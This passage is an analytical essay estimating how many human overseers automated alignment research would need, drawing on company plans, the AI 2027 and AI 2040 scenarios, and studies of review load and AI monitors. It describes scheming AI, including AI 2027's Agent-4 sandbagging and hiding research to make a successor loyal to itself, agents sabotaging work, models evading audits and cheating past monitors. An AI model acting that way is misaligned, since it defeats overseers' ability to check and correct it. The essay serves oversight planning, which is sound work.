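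A company could also slow down until its overseers catch up. Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and has committed OpenAI to holding back further scaling, alone if necessary, but argues that one company's restraint will not be enough. Slowing down would lengthen *W* and make late training more feasible. But before it gained that extra time, the company would already need people who could recognise that it should slow down.

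A partial slowdown may also leave overseers with as much to do as before. During the August 2026 slowdown described earlier, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, and the rise in those models' share offset about 85% of the drop. The most dangerous work shrank, as intended, but the total amount of training and experimentation hardly changed.

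### Anthropic's bumpers

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic's Sam Bowman starts from the view that nobody will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will work. He compares his alternative to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model as well as they can, then audit it in many largely independent ways. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once the model seemed well aligned, they would release it gradually and keep monitoring it, and they would look for the cause again if they saw a serious warning sign.

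The models Bowman has in mind are about as capable as human experts and would carry out the first important automated alignment projects. People would routinely spot-check the models' work. Bowman considers these checks one of several obstacles for a model that tries to hide its intentions, along with tools that read its internal activity and tests it can't easily distinguish from real situations. Because he relies on all of these safeguards together, the human checks need not be continuous.

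Under the plan, people have much more to do after a warning sign. They may have to read training logs, examine the training data, test earlier versions of the model or design small experiments to find out what went wrong. Some signs will be unclear, because no sharp line in behavioural tests separates a mistake from a deliberate pattern of bad behaviour. The procedure can't run without experts, because by Bowman's standard a sign deserves a reaction if it leads "well-informed experts" to think that the model is less aligned than expected, or that there is more than a negligible chance of severe misalignment.

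They also have to judge how much a pass is worth after several failures. Each round of retraining may favour models that evade the audits, and Bowman adds that the danger depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with. A small calculation illustrates the second point. Suppose that a training attempt produces a misaligned model with probability *p*, that a misaligned model evades all the audits with probability *q*, and that an aligned model always passes. The probability that a model is misaligned even though it has passed is

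*pq* ÷ [*pq* + (1 − *p*)].

If *q* is 1% and *p* is 50%, the result is about 1%. If repeated failures convince the overseers that *p* is closer to 99%, the result rises to about 50%, even though the audits are as good as before. If repeated retraining also makes models better at evasion, *q* rises and the result gets worse. Bowman thinks that a developer with excellent versions of all the audits might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three audits, a handful of repetitions could be too many. He wants the developer to change plans if attempts keep failing in the same way, though deciding when that point has come is a matter of judgement.

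Bowman wants around half a dozen methods, each built to the standard of a substantial production effort, and a separate group of researchers who know all the audits and try to build a misaligned model that passes them. This seems to require a sizeable staff, though he gives no number. He says Anthropic was hiring for this work across several teams, two of them new. None of the steps in his plan involves training people.

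This is some evidence against attributing the just-in-time assumption to Anthropic. Bowman thought that models able to automate much of AI research might be a couple of years away, and the company was already recruiting. He expects the audits to become less reliable on more capable systems, and he hopes that the early models will automate much of the safety research for those systems. That is a step toward hand-off, although he does not say that people would stop contributing. His earlier essay *The Checklist* (2024) also includes a phase in which AI speeds up safety research considerably and people can still at least loosely follow what it does.

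Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about a possible shortage. As described earlier, it forecasts that human review will become the bottleneck, so it is unlikely to be completely confident in its present staff. But Leike, writing for the company in 2026, emphasises how little time his team spends on decisions of taste, which suggests that a few people could make such decisions for a much larger body of research. Both can be true if reading the output takes far more time than choosing the directions. Anthropic would then mainly need more reviewers, or better tools for them, and could manage with its existing research leaders.

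### Google DeepMind's amplified oversight

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is mainly about preventing misuse and misalignment. One of its central ideas is amplified oversight, the company's term for scalable oversight. It aims to let people judge an AI system's output as well as they could if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for opposing answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments, and a person chooses between the answers.

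If amplified oversight worked well on research, overseers would need less expertise and less time to train. That would help both a company that relies on its present staff and one that trains people late. Google DeepMind noted that the approach could be used to hand safety research to AI, but it did not write the paper primarily as a plan for doing so. Anything the paper omits about recruiting overseers is therefore weak evidence of what the company believes about training them.

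### Whether present staff could be enough

OpenAI and Anthropic may be right not to plan for a large new workforce, partly because automation gives researchers more time to review. Suppose researchers spend four days a week writing code and running experiments, and one day judging results. If agents take over the coding and experiments, the researchers can spend all five days judging. The company would then have five times the reviewing capacity without hiring anyone, and the reviewers would already know the field.

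Nor do reviewers have to read everything. Suppose that 1% of the papers agents write contain a serious flaw. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers need to read a random sample of *n* papers such that

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* = 299. This holds whether the agents wrote ten thousand papers or a million. Thirty people reading one paper a day would finish in ten working days, and a single find could prompt a wider search. A team the size of Leike's could do that regularly.

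Companies also have some control over how hard the work is to follow. Leike told Filan that an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to its owner and doesn't have to compete in the market. A company can therefore accept a slower system that works in small steps and lets people give feedback on each. Additional reviewers are of limited help on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so the money for training them might be better spent on improving tests.

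This argument is strong for research with clear results, at least while agents still need frequent direction. It weakens when flaws are rare or hard to see. If one paper in ten thousand contains deliberate sabotage, the sample has to grow to about 30,000 papers, which would take the same thirty people about four years to review. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every flaw in the papers they read. If they miss half, the original sample has to double to about 600 papers. Sampling helps even less with the overall safety assessment, because there is only one for each new system and its errors may lie in an assumption that every sampled paper shares.

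The extra reviewing time is uncertain too, because a company under competitive pressure may ask researchers to spend it running more agents. The company is also likely to want the people best able to judge an assessment to work on incident investigations and release decisions. If Leike was right in 2023 that overseeing a fully automated programme might require different skills, experience with today's agents may not be enough preparation.

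Outsiders could better judge whether companies have enough staff to oversee automated alignment research if companies published how many people review it, how many hours they spend on it and how much they leave unread. OpenAI already publishes the corresponding figures for its agents' working time. Without such numbers, it is plausible that current staff are enough for 2026, but much less certain that they will be enough for 2028.

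Neither company has announced a policy of training overseers late, but both risk doing so anyway. A company that expects its present staff to suffice has no reason to train more people in advance, and if it discovers in 2027 or 2028 that it needs more, it can only train them late.

The table sets the plans against the five questions. The entries for Superalignment combine the announcement with Leike's interviews.

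| Plan | Work left to people | How many people | Skill needed | By when | How supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 approach | Reviewing alignment research done by AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | General hiring of research engineers and scientists; training not stated |
| OpenAI, 2023 Superalignment | The 0.1–1% of tasks that AI does not do, and following its work at a high level | About 20 at the start; unlikely to exceed 100 | Machine learning; later perhaps "a very different skillset" | Automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026; superintelligence alignment solved by mid-2027 | Hiring machine learning experts new to alignment; training not stated |
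| OpenAI, September 2026 account | Setting priorities, judging ideas and results, deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy | Not stated | Not stated | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, bumpers plan | Spot-checking work, judging warning signs, finding causes, testing the audits | Not stated | "Well-informed experts" for judging warning signs | Before relying on models that can automate much of AI research, which Bowman thought plausible within a couple of years | Hiring across several teams; no training step in the plan |

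## What independent plans and scenarios require of human overseers

Writers outside the AI companies have also planned for automated alignment research. They can assume more freely than a company can that development will slow down, and they mostly acknowledge that few people are able to judge the research. They are less specific about where more such people would come from.

### Experts needed before the agents are ready

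Carlsmith worries that people may be unable to evaluate automated alignment research, that the AIs may be scheming, and that the project may lack time, data, computing power or staff. He considers such shortages extremely serious and admits that he has no fancy answer to them. In his view, someone has to do the work, and developers have to make time for it by restraining capabilities.

The shortage of data is the most difficult shortage to reconcile with training overseers late. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research and few experts who can give feedback. Developers may need both to get research of top human quality out of an AI, even one that is already capable of it. The just-in-time assumption is that training can begin when capable research agents arrive, but experts have to start supplying examples and feedback before then. Without these experts, agents might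 become good at capabilities research, where a metric can often replace an expert's opinion, well before they become good at alignment research.

Carlsmith's point that people can review research without delaying it also holds only while things are going well. Once reviewers find a problem, they have to work out which later results depend on it, and the agents may have to wait. A staff large enough for routine review could then be too small, much as Bowman's audits create far more work after a warning sign.

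Scheming would raise the requirement further. A scheming agent might sabotage its research, or it might withhold its best ideas, which a reviewer could miss even if every paper it produced was sound. Carlsmith thinks people might still get safe, expert-level research from such an agent, but he calls this "quite scary". They would probably need to be very good at judging the research itself, because they could put little trust in the agent's good record.

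The order in which Carlsmith would automate the work makes it easier to train overseers late. AI agents would begin with experiments, so an organisation would need experimentalists first and would have longer to find people who can judge conceptual arguments. Carlsmith also expects commercial demand to help somewhat, since every industry that wants to automate its research will need ways to check AI output. That help could arrive too late if AI research speeds up long before other sciences do.

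Some writers have drafted playbooks for a single developer that expects AI to automate AI research within about three years. In these playbooks, retiring human researchers can be an acceptable goal, provided the agents are at least as trustworthy as the people and institutions they replace, and at least as capable in everything that affects safety. People have to judge whether the agents meet that standard. They may also have work to do afterwards, during a recovery phase in which staff could still discover that they deferred to the agents too soon.

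Human overseers would struggle to keep up. If agents did a hundred years' worth of human safety research in one year, people would receive nearly two years' worth every week. Automatic monitors could read most of it, but each developer would then need a team to build the monitors, test them and investigate what they flag.

Playbooks of this kind can also include an argument for acting early. Current systems are much less dangerous than future ones, so a developer should devote most of its safety effort to preparation and favour measures that take a long time to implement. Training people would seem to qualify, but the usual examples are better security, public warnings about risk, and methods for getting safety research out of AIs.

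### Hiring in the middle of a crisis

The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of overseers at work. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it as a forecast with two endings, and they recommend neither.

In the AI 2027 scenario, every OpenBrain researcher becomes the manager of a team of AIs in January 2027. By March the company has Agent-3, which codes better than any human engineer, and it keeps its engineers mainly because they are good at managing copies of Agent-3. Some of their research taste is hard to train into an AI because feedback on research decisions is slow and there is little data.

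Starting in April, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. OpenBrain keeps the human workload manageable by having an older model, Agent-2, do part of the supervision, but this means a less capable model is supervising a more capable one.

How serious this is depends on whether "Agent-3" means the whole system or a single copy. If "several days" means three and the sentence describes the whole system's output, OpenBrain could keep up by tripling its monitoring staff. If it describes a single copy's output, checking all 200,000 copies at the same rate would take 600,000 people. The second reading is probably closer, because *AI 2027* also describes Agent-3's output as so large that people can monitor only a small minority of it.

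In June most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully. Some don't realise this and do harm by micromanaging their AIs. The work would still slow by half without the best researchers, but they spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AIs have found. They work in shifts around the clock and burn themselves out.

Meanwhile the company has lost some of the people it might have called on. In May its contract with the US Department of Defense begins to require staff to have security clearances within two months. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreign staff, as well as some people sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they might leak. The project is so automated by then that the company barely notices they are gone.

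By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. The first evidence is ambiguous. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to do them badly. Tools that read its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover, but those tools are known to raise false alarms. The human alignment researchers find the pattern worrying enough to write a memo, which someone leaks. In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to slow down.

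OpenBrain looks for more overseers only at this point. In October it quickly vets several dozen leading alignment researchers from outside and brings them into the project, which quintuples its expertise. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that about ten people in the secret project had at least a year's experience of working out how to align superhuman AI, so quintupling that number takes only about forty more. Many others in the project had spent years training and testing weaker systems, but had only recently begun to think about superhuman ones.

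The newcomers are useful almost immediately because they already specialize in reading models' internal activity. They take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them from one another and ask each the same questions about its research. All the copies reply that the techniques are too complicated for people to understand. A recruit with a few weeks' training might well have accepted this answer, but the newcomers know enough to doubt it. They press for details, and the copies give contradictory answers. Agent-4 turns out to have largely solved the problem of interpreting AI systems and hidden the solution so that it can make the next AI loyal to itself.

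OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a less capable system that reasons in plain English. The overseers can read its reasoning, which makes their job much easier. Hundreds more alignment researchers join during December, and by January 2028 the project has an aligned successor, Safer-2. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding. Without them, the work would take hundreds of top researchers many years. People stay involved because they don't fully trust the AIs. They read the experiment reports and safety cases, argue with each other about them, and study the AIs' reasoning to see which goals training has instilled.

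This ending comes closer to the just-in-time overseer assumption than any of the company plans, but it mostly describes late hiring. The first several dozen recruits are already experts, so they only need time to learn about the project. The project still depends on the universities, non-profits and rival companies where they spent the previous years developing that expertise.

The hundreds who come in December are harder to explain. Transformer's 2025 count for the whole field was about 600, and even 200 recruits would be a third of that. The field may have grown by then, and some recruits could come from competitors. In November the US government effectively closes the AI projects of OpenBrain's five nearest American rivals, and much of their staff moves to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say where the hundreds come from, and nobody in the scenario runs a training programme.

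If some of them were new to alignment, they learned it very fast. *W* is about nine months, from Agent-3's arrival in March to the December intake. Security vetting at the pace of the earlier clearances could take two of those months, leaving about seven for training.

A company that recruits overseers late also has to know whom to recruit. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, suspects that its own AI is misaligned too, but it has even less expertise than OpenBrain had in August. Hundreds of experts in both countries claim to have a safe method. DeepCent picks one that everyone in the room finds convincing, and it doesn't work. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that alignment has no established best practice, and that for almost any method, it has been easy for years to find at least one expert who will call it safe. A company would therefore need some good judges already in place to choose the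 others.

The new team doesn't stay ahead for long. By April 2028, almost half a million copies of Safer-4 are doing research at 40 times human speed, the equivalent of 20 million people. If OpenBrain has 500 overseers, each is responsible for the equivalent of 40,000 people, four times as many as in Leike's plan for the Superalignment team. AIs have written most of the safety case and the tests. They also tutor the technical staff, but at "a maddeningly slow rate" compared with the research. Some staff beg for more time, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, though Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

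### Ten more years

In July 2026 the same group, a non-profit called the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, this time as a recommendation. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its message is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

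Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's lead writer, explained the reasoning that month in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He doubts that a few months would be enough to solve alignment, even with help from AIs as good as top human experts. Developers would probably have to halt several times and sometimes start over with a different design, and an AI could conceal its faults until it no longer needed to. "Most things take more than three months," he said. His view on this point is much less hopeful than the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain gets from the vote to an aligned system in about three months.

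Plan A has human experts do their most important work early. Developers first build strong controls, in which AIs from different companies watch each other while other AIs try to evade the controls. Kokotajlo thinks this is achievable for tasks at human level because it "does bottom out in human judgement". An expert can look at what an AI did and say what it should have done. Researchers then spend a couple of years doing ordinary science, in which they change the training, see how the AIs change, and redesign the AIs so that their reasoning is easier to read.

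The intended result is AIs that match top human experts and are honest in a way that people understand fairly well, although perhaps not in every situation. Capabilities stay at that level from the mid-2030s while vast numbers of these AIs work on more reliable solutions, and the pause continues if they fail.

Training overseers late looks far more reasonable here than in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo discussed a president making the deal in 2028 or 2029. Someone who began a two-year apprenticeship then would finish years before AIs reached expert level. The overseers would also have longer to practise on systems whose work people can still judge, because the deal limits AI capabilities.

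They would also have much more to practise on. Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, so a graduate student or an official in a third country could learn from the same material as a company's own staff. In *AI 2027*, outside experts see none of this material until the crisis. But openness also creates more work. Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies while everyone else can check what they are doing, so many organisations would need people who can tell a sound result from a misleading one.

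The group puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, about when the deal would have to be made. An organisation that waits for the deal before training anyone is therefore counting on an outcome that even the plan's proponents consider unlikely. If it trains people early and the deal is made, they will still be useful, as long as their skills keep up with the systems.

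### A lead of a few months

The group also has a roadmap for a worse case, which it calls Plan C, where there is no international deal and a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. The company keeps improving its AIs until they could run AI research and safety work if they were trustworthy. Then it pauses, turns its AI labour to safety, and uses most of its lead to prepare for hand-off. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reports that the roadmap's two writers consider it a very rough draft and say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome.

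The reason for pausing so late is that more capable AIs get more safety work done in the same number of months. But the writers would usually stop at the hand-off threshold, because they expect human understanding to become the bottleneck. Smarter AIs wouldn't produce more usable research if the company had to hold them back until people understood the results well enough to be sure they were right.

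If that is correct, additional overseers would be extremely valuable during the pause. Twice as many competent readers could check up to twice as many separate results before the lead ran out, although they would speed up the overall safety assessment much less. But nobody could train them during the pause. Even if the company had a twelve-month lead and used all of it for the pause, people who need two years of training would have to start at least a year before the pause began.

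That puts their training in or soon after what the roadmap calls the preparation phase, which has already begun and ends roughly when AI makes research labour three times as productive. It is hard to tell how close that is. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 days of agent effort to each human workday measures how much work the company delegates, not how much more productive its researchers have become.

The roadmap considers supplying better overseers by copying human brains into computers. The copies could work at AI speed and would spare people from trusting an AI's judgement on tasks that are hard to check. One of the writers guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years after fairly powerful AIs arrive and might cost trillions of dollars, and calls it "almost hopeless" under Plan C. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancing human researchers, but similarly doubts whether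 there would be time. A conventional two-year apprenticeship would be quicker than either of them expects these approaches to be, and much cheaper.

The roadmap favours measuring when human involvement stops helping and then handing over to the AIs deliberately, rather than keeping people involved for as long as possible. It predicts that companies will instead raise capabilities too fast and then hand off too late, out of a misplaced wish to stay in the loop. Control would then pass to the AIs anyway, once people had become too slow to follow events. Overseers would therefore also have to judge when they are no longer useful, and OpenBrain's micromanagers show how badly people might do this.

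The table puts the five questions from the company plans to these plans and scenarios.

| Plan or scenario | Work left to people | How many people | Skill needed | By when | How supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's alignment MVP path | Giving examples and feedback, evaluating research, stepping in when there is a problem | No number; experts are scarce | Ability to judge research at the level of top human experts | Before the alignment MVP exists, and until hand-off | More investment in staff; restraint on capabilities to gain time |
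| Playbooks for one developer on a short deadline | Building and testing monitors, deciding when agents can replace staff, looking for signs of a mistaken hand-off | A dedicated team for monitoring alone | Judging whether agents match people in everything that affects safety | Within about three years | Early preparation, mainly of security and technical methods |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Questioning the AIs, reading their reasoning, experiment reports and safety cases | About ten with experience, then several dozen more, then hundreds | Experience in alignment, especially in interpreting models | October 2027 to January 2028 | Fast vetting of outside experts; source of the later hundreds not stated |
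| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Saying what correct behaviour is, testing controls, studying how training changes the AIs | People across several companies and countries | Expert judgement of work at human level | From a deal in 2028 or 2029 until 2040 | Years of practice on published research and on AIs of roughly human level |
| *AI 2040* roadmap, Plan C | Understanding AI research well enough to rely on it, deciding when to hand off | Not stated | Not stated | Before a lead of 1–12 months runs out | Brain emulation considered, but "almost hopeless" in the time available |

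## How many overseers automated research would need

The number of overseers depends mainly on how much of the agents' output people have to read closely. Plausible assumptions give anything from about twenty people to more than a thousand.

Review load is the hours of human checking that a given volume of AI-produced research requires. Suppose agents write *N* reports a week, people review a share *s* of them, each review takes *h* hours, and an overseer can manage *H* hours of careful review a week. Then

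overseers needed = (*N* × *s* × *h*) ÷ *H*.

If a company reviews 10% of 1,000 reports a week and each review takes 20 hours, it needs 2,000 hours of review a week. That takes 80 overseers who each spend 25 hours a week reviewing. If the weekly number of reports doubles every three months and nothing else changes, the company needs 320 overseers after six months and 1,280 after a year. To manage with the original 80 after a year, it would have to cut the share it reviews from 10% to about 0.6%, or the time per review from 20 hours to an hour and a quarter.

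These numbers are illustrative. Volume is the easiest input to observe, but it is still hard to estimate. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as without AI, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, and estimates that coding agents alone have at least doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. If the number of reports grew by these factors, the 80 overseers in the example would become 640, 320 or 160.

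The least certain numbers are the share of reports to review and the hours each review takes. A reviewer might confirm a benchmark score in minutes but need weeks to check an argument that a model is not scheming. *AI 2027* gives several days of checking for each day of Agent-3's work, but that figure is a guess made for a scenario. The share that needs review depends on how often the unread reports are wrong, which is hard to know without reading them.

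The formula also leaves out the overall safety assessment. Fifty people can't finish it fifty times as fast as one person, because somebody has to consider all the evidence together.

### When code outgrew its reviewers

Software companies have already met this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged. The company reached the goal after ten months, by which time it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

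The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, about 21% compared with about 39% before, and approved many of the others without comment.

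In these figures, the share of pull requests that people reviewed carefully fell, while each person did about as much careful reviewing as before. Multiplying 3.1 by 21/39 gives about 1.7, so the number of pull requests that received a written human comment grew only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. The extra pull requests went to AI or got a quick approval. This can happen without a company deliberately lowering its standards, because the share that people read carefully falls whenever output grows faster than the staff.

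The company seems to have come to little harm so far. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures are coarse and miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Alignment research would be a harsher test because people often notice when faulty software fails but may not notice when a safety assessment is wrong.

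Anthropic has run into the same limit. In its June 2026 account of AI in its own work, it called human code review "a new bottleneck" and said staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it merges. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so AI review clearly adds something. The result is a weaker argument for dropping human review, because the other two thirds would still have reached users.

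### What people contributed to Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's two 2026 studies of automated researchers show how small the human share of a project can become. In April's nine-agent experiment, people suggested vague starting points, such as trying tools that read a model's internal activity. These suggestions took almost no effort, but Anthropic found that without them the agents scored less than 0.7 instead of 0.97.

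By August, even suggestions seemed unnecessary on some problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the revised version of a study of ten alignment failures, reports that giving each of five agents a different human idea did not improve the results either.

In that study, each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU to improve a small open model. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

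(score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before the training. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over several benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would get 40%, where an ordinary average would give 57%. The agents therefore gained little by neglecting a benchmark. Their best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

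The human baseline came from 28 researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI to find papers and write the idea up, but the concept had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

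The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents saw their scores and tried again, making between 44 and 221 attempts at each failure, while the researchers submitted an idea and could not improve it. Taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and that six researchers averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The study is good evidence that agents can search through methods much faster than people, but it provides little evidence of how the same researchers would have done with a week and a GPU.

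Chen and colleagues then tried a case closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. These results cover only the ten failures, so they do not mean that 60 hours of agent work could replace Anthropic's alignment training.

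In the August study, people chose the failures and set the conditions for success. The team used benchmarks only after validating them extensively, kept one hidden, and banned agents from copying the behaviour of stronger models. It also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. Once these rules were in place, AI did most of the checking as well as the research.

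A small human share can still be a lot of work when the total is large. The agents wrote up 1,601 methods. If each took 20 hours to review, one person reviewing for 25 hours a week would need almost 25 years to get through them. Reviewing only the ten winners would take eight weeks. Producing the work is also cheaper than reviewing it, which encourages producing more than anyone can read. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of the model and $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding GPUs, while one 20-hour review would cost $3,000.

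The best of 150 noisy results usually looks better than it is, and a reviewer has to know about the other 149 to correct for that. Reading only the best results is therefore not enough for a safety assessment, though it is a sensible way to find a good method.

### Research without a benchmark

All ten failures already had definitions and ways to measure them. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In the revision, Chen and colleagues dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". They warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

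Progress on alignment could be slower because some failures have no benchmark and others may appear only when an agent works on a task for days. Testing a fix for the second kind would take many long runs, so agents could not try hundreds of ideas as they did with 30-minute training runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then advance more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

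Slower research would produce fewer reports, but each might need much more human attention. Without a score to pick out ten promising methods from 1,601, people would have to read about more of them, and reading an argument takes longer than checking a number.

One reader may not be enough either. Anthropic has built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, with labels that record which of the two experienced researchers preferred. The company looked for pairs on which people agree, since agreement on research proposals is hard to get. It still estimates that human researchers agree with the labels only 77% of the time. If three researchers judged each pair independently and the majority decided, they would match the label about 87% of the time, since

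0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.87.

Three readers per report would also raise the number of overseers in the example from 80 to 240. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because researchers with similar backgrounds tend to make similar mistakes. Preference labels can also be wrong, so even perfect agreement would not show that the reviewers had chosen the better experiment.

### AI critics, samples and alarms

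Scalable oversight could reduce the hours per review. Carlsmith lists several methods besides debate. An organisation can split an evaluation into small tasks for people and AIs, or train an AI to imitate human judgements and use it to replace some reviewers. It can also spend heavily on a few very thorough evaluations and train a cheaper AI to reproduce their verdicts. If these methods halved the time per review, the company in the example would need 40 people instead of 80, but with volume doubling every three months, it would need 80 again three months later.

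Saving a qualified reader time does not make the qualification unnecessary. Carlsmith doubts that listening to AIs debate would be enough for the untrained workers in the string theory example, presumably because they could not tell which disputed points mattered. String theorists might be equally lost with superhuman work in their own field, though the first overseers will not have to judge work at that level.

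The example is a thought experiment, and how far these methods can go is an open question. At present they seem more likely to make experts faster than to replace them. An AI that imitates human judgements also needs good judgements to learn from, so some experts have to do the work before the AI can take it over. This makes it harder to rely on scalable oversight to fill a gap left by training overseers late.

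With random sampling, the number of reviewers doesn't have to grow with the number of papers. As calculated earlier, a sample of 299 papers gives a 95% chance of finding a flaw that affects one paper in a hundred. At 20 hours per paper, reviewing that sample would take 5,980 hours, or 19 people over a 13-week quarter. But a sample mainly shows how common flaws are. A company about to release a model also has to know whether the particular reports behind that decision are sound, so someone has to read those reports whatever the sample shows.

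A company could instead have an AI monitor read every report and send only the suspicious ones to people. In the August study, AI monitors found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts. Suppose that 24 of the 1,000 weekly reports in the example involve cheating, and that the monitor flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. People would then receive about 19 reports that involve cheating and 49 honest ones. Reviewing them would take 55 overseers, who would spend most of their time on false alarms, and about five reports that involve cheating would go unread each week. If the monitor flagged only 1% of the honest reports, 24 overseers would be enough, but it would still miss the same five. People would have to read some of the reports the monitor had not flagged to find out how many cases of cheating it misses.

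Reviewing only flagged work therefore reduces the number of overseers needed only to the extent that the monitor can be trusted. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted towards safety work with nearer-term uses. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that put a model's internal activity into words, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

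The older method of reading what a model writes may also be getting weaker. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The monitors in the August study read the agents' written reasoning, so a company that based the size of its review staff on how well those monitors worked in 2026 could have too few reviewers for the next generation of agents.

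### Agents that choose better experiments

People would have less to read if agents ran fewer pointless experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which is unrelated to TASTE, measured how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The models could only propose experiments and interpret the results, and the same coding agent always ran the experiments. The benchmark had eight open-ended AI research tasks, each with a budget of 40 GPU hours. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent but had no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results.

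The main measure was how much computing time a model needed to match the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

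Gains of this size probably won't reduce the review load, because a company is more likely to keep its GPUs busy and collect more findings than to run fewer experiments for the same findings. If it did run fewer experiments, and that meant fewer reports, the gains could offset much of the growth in volume.

The agents' remaining weaknesses also make more work for reviewers. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so an overseer would have to work out whether a reported improvement was real or have someone repeat the run.

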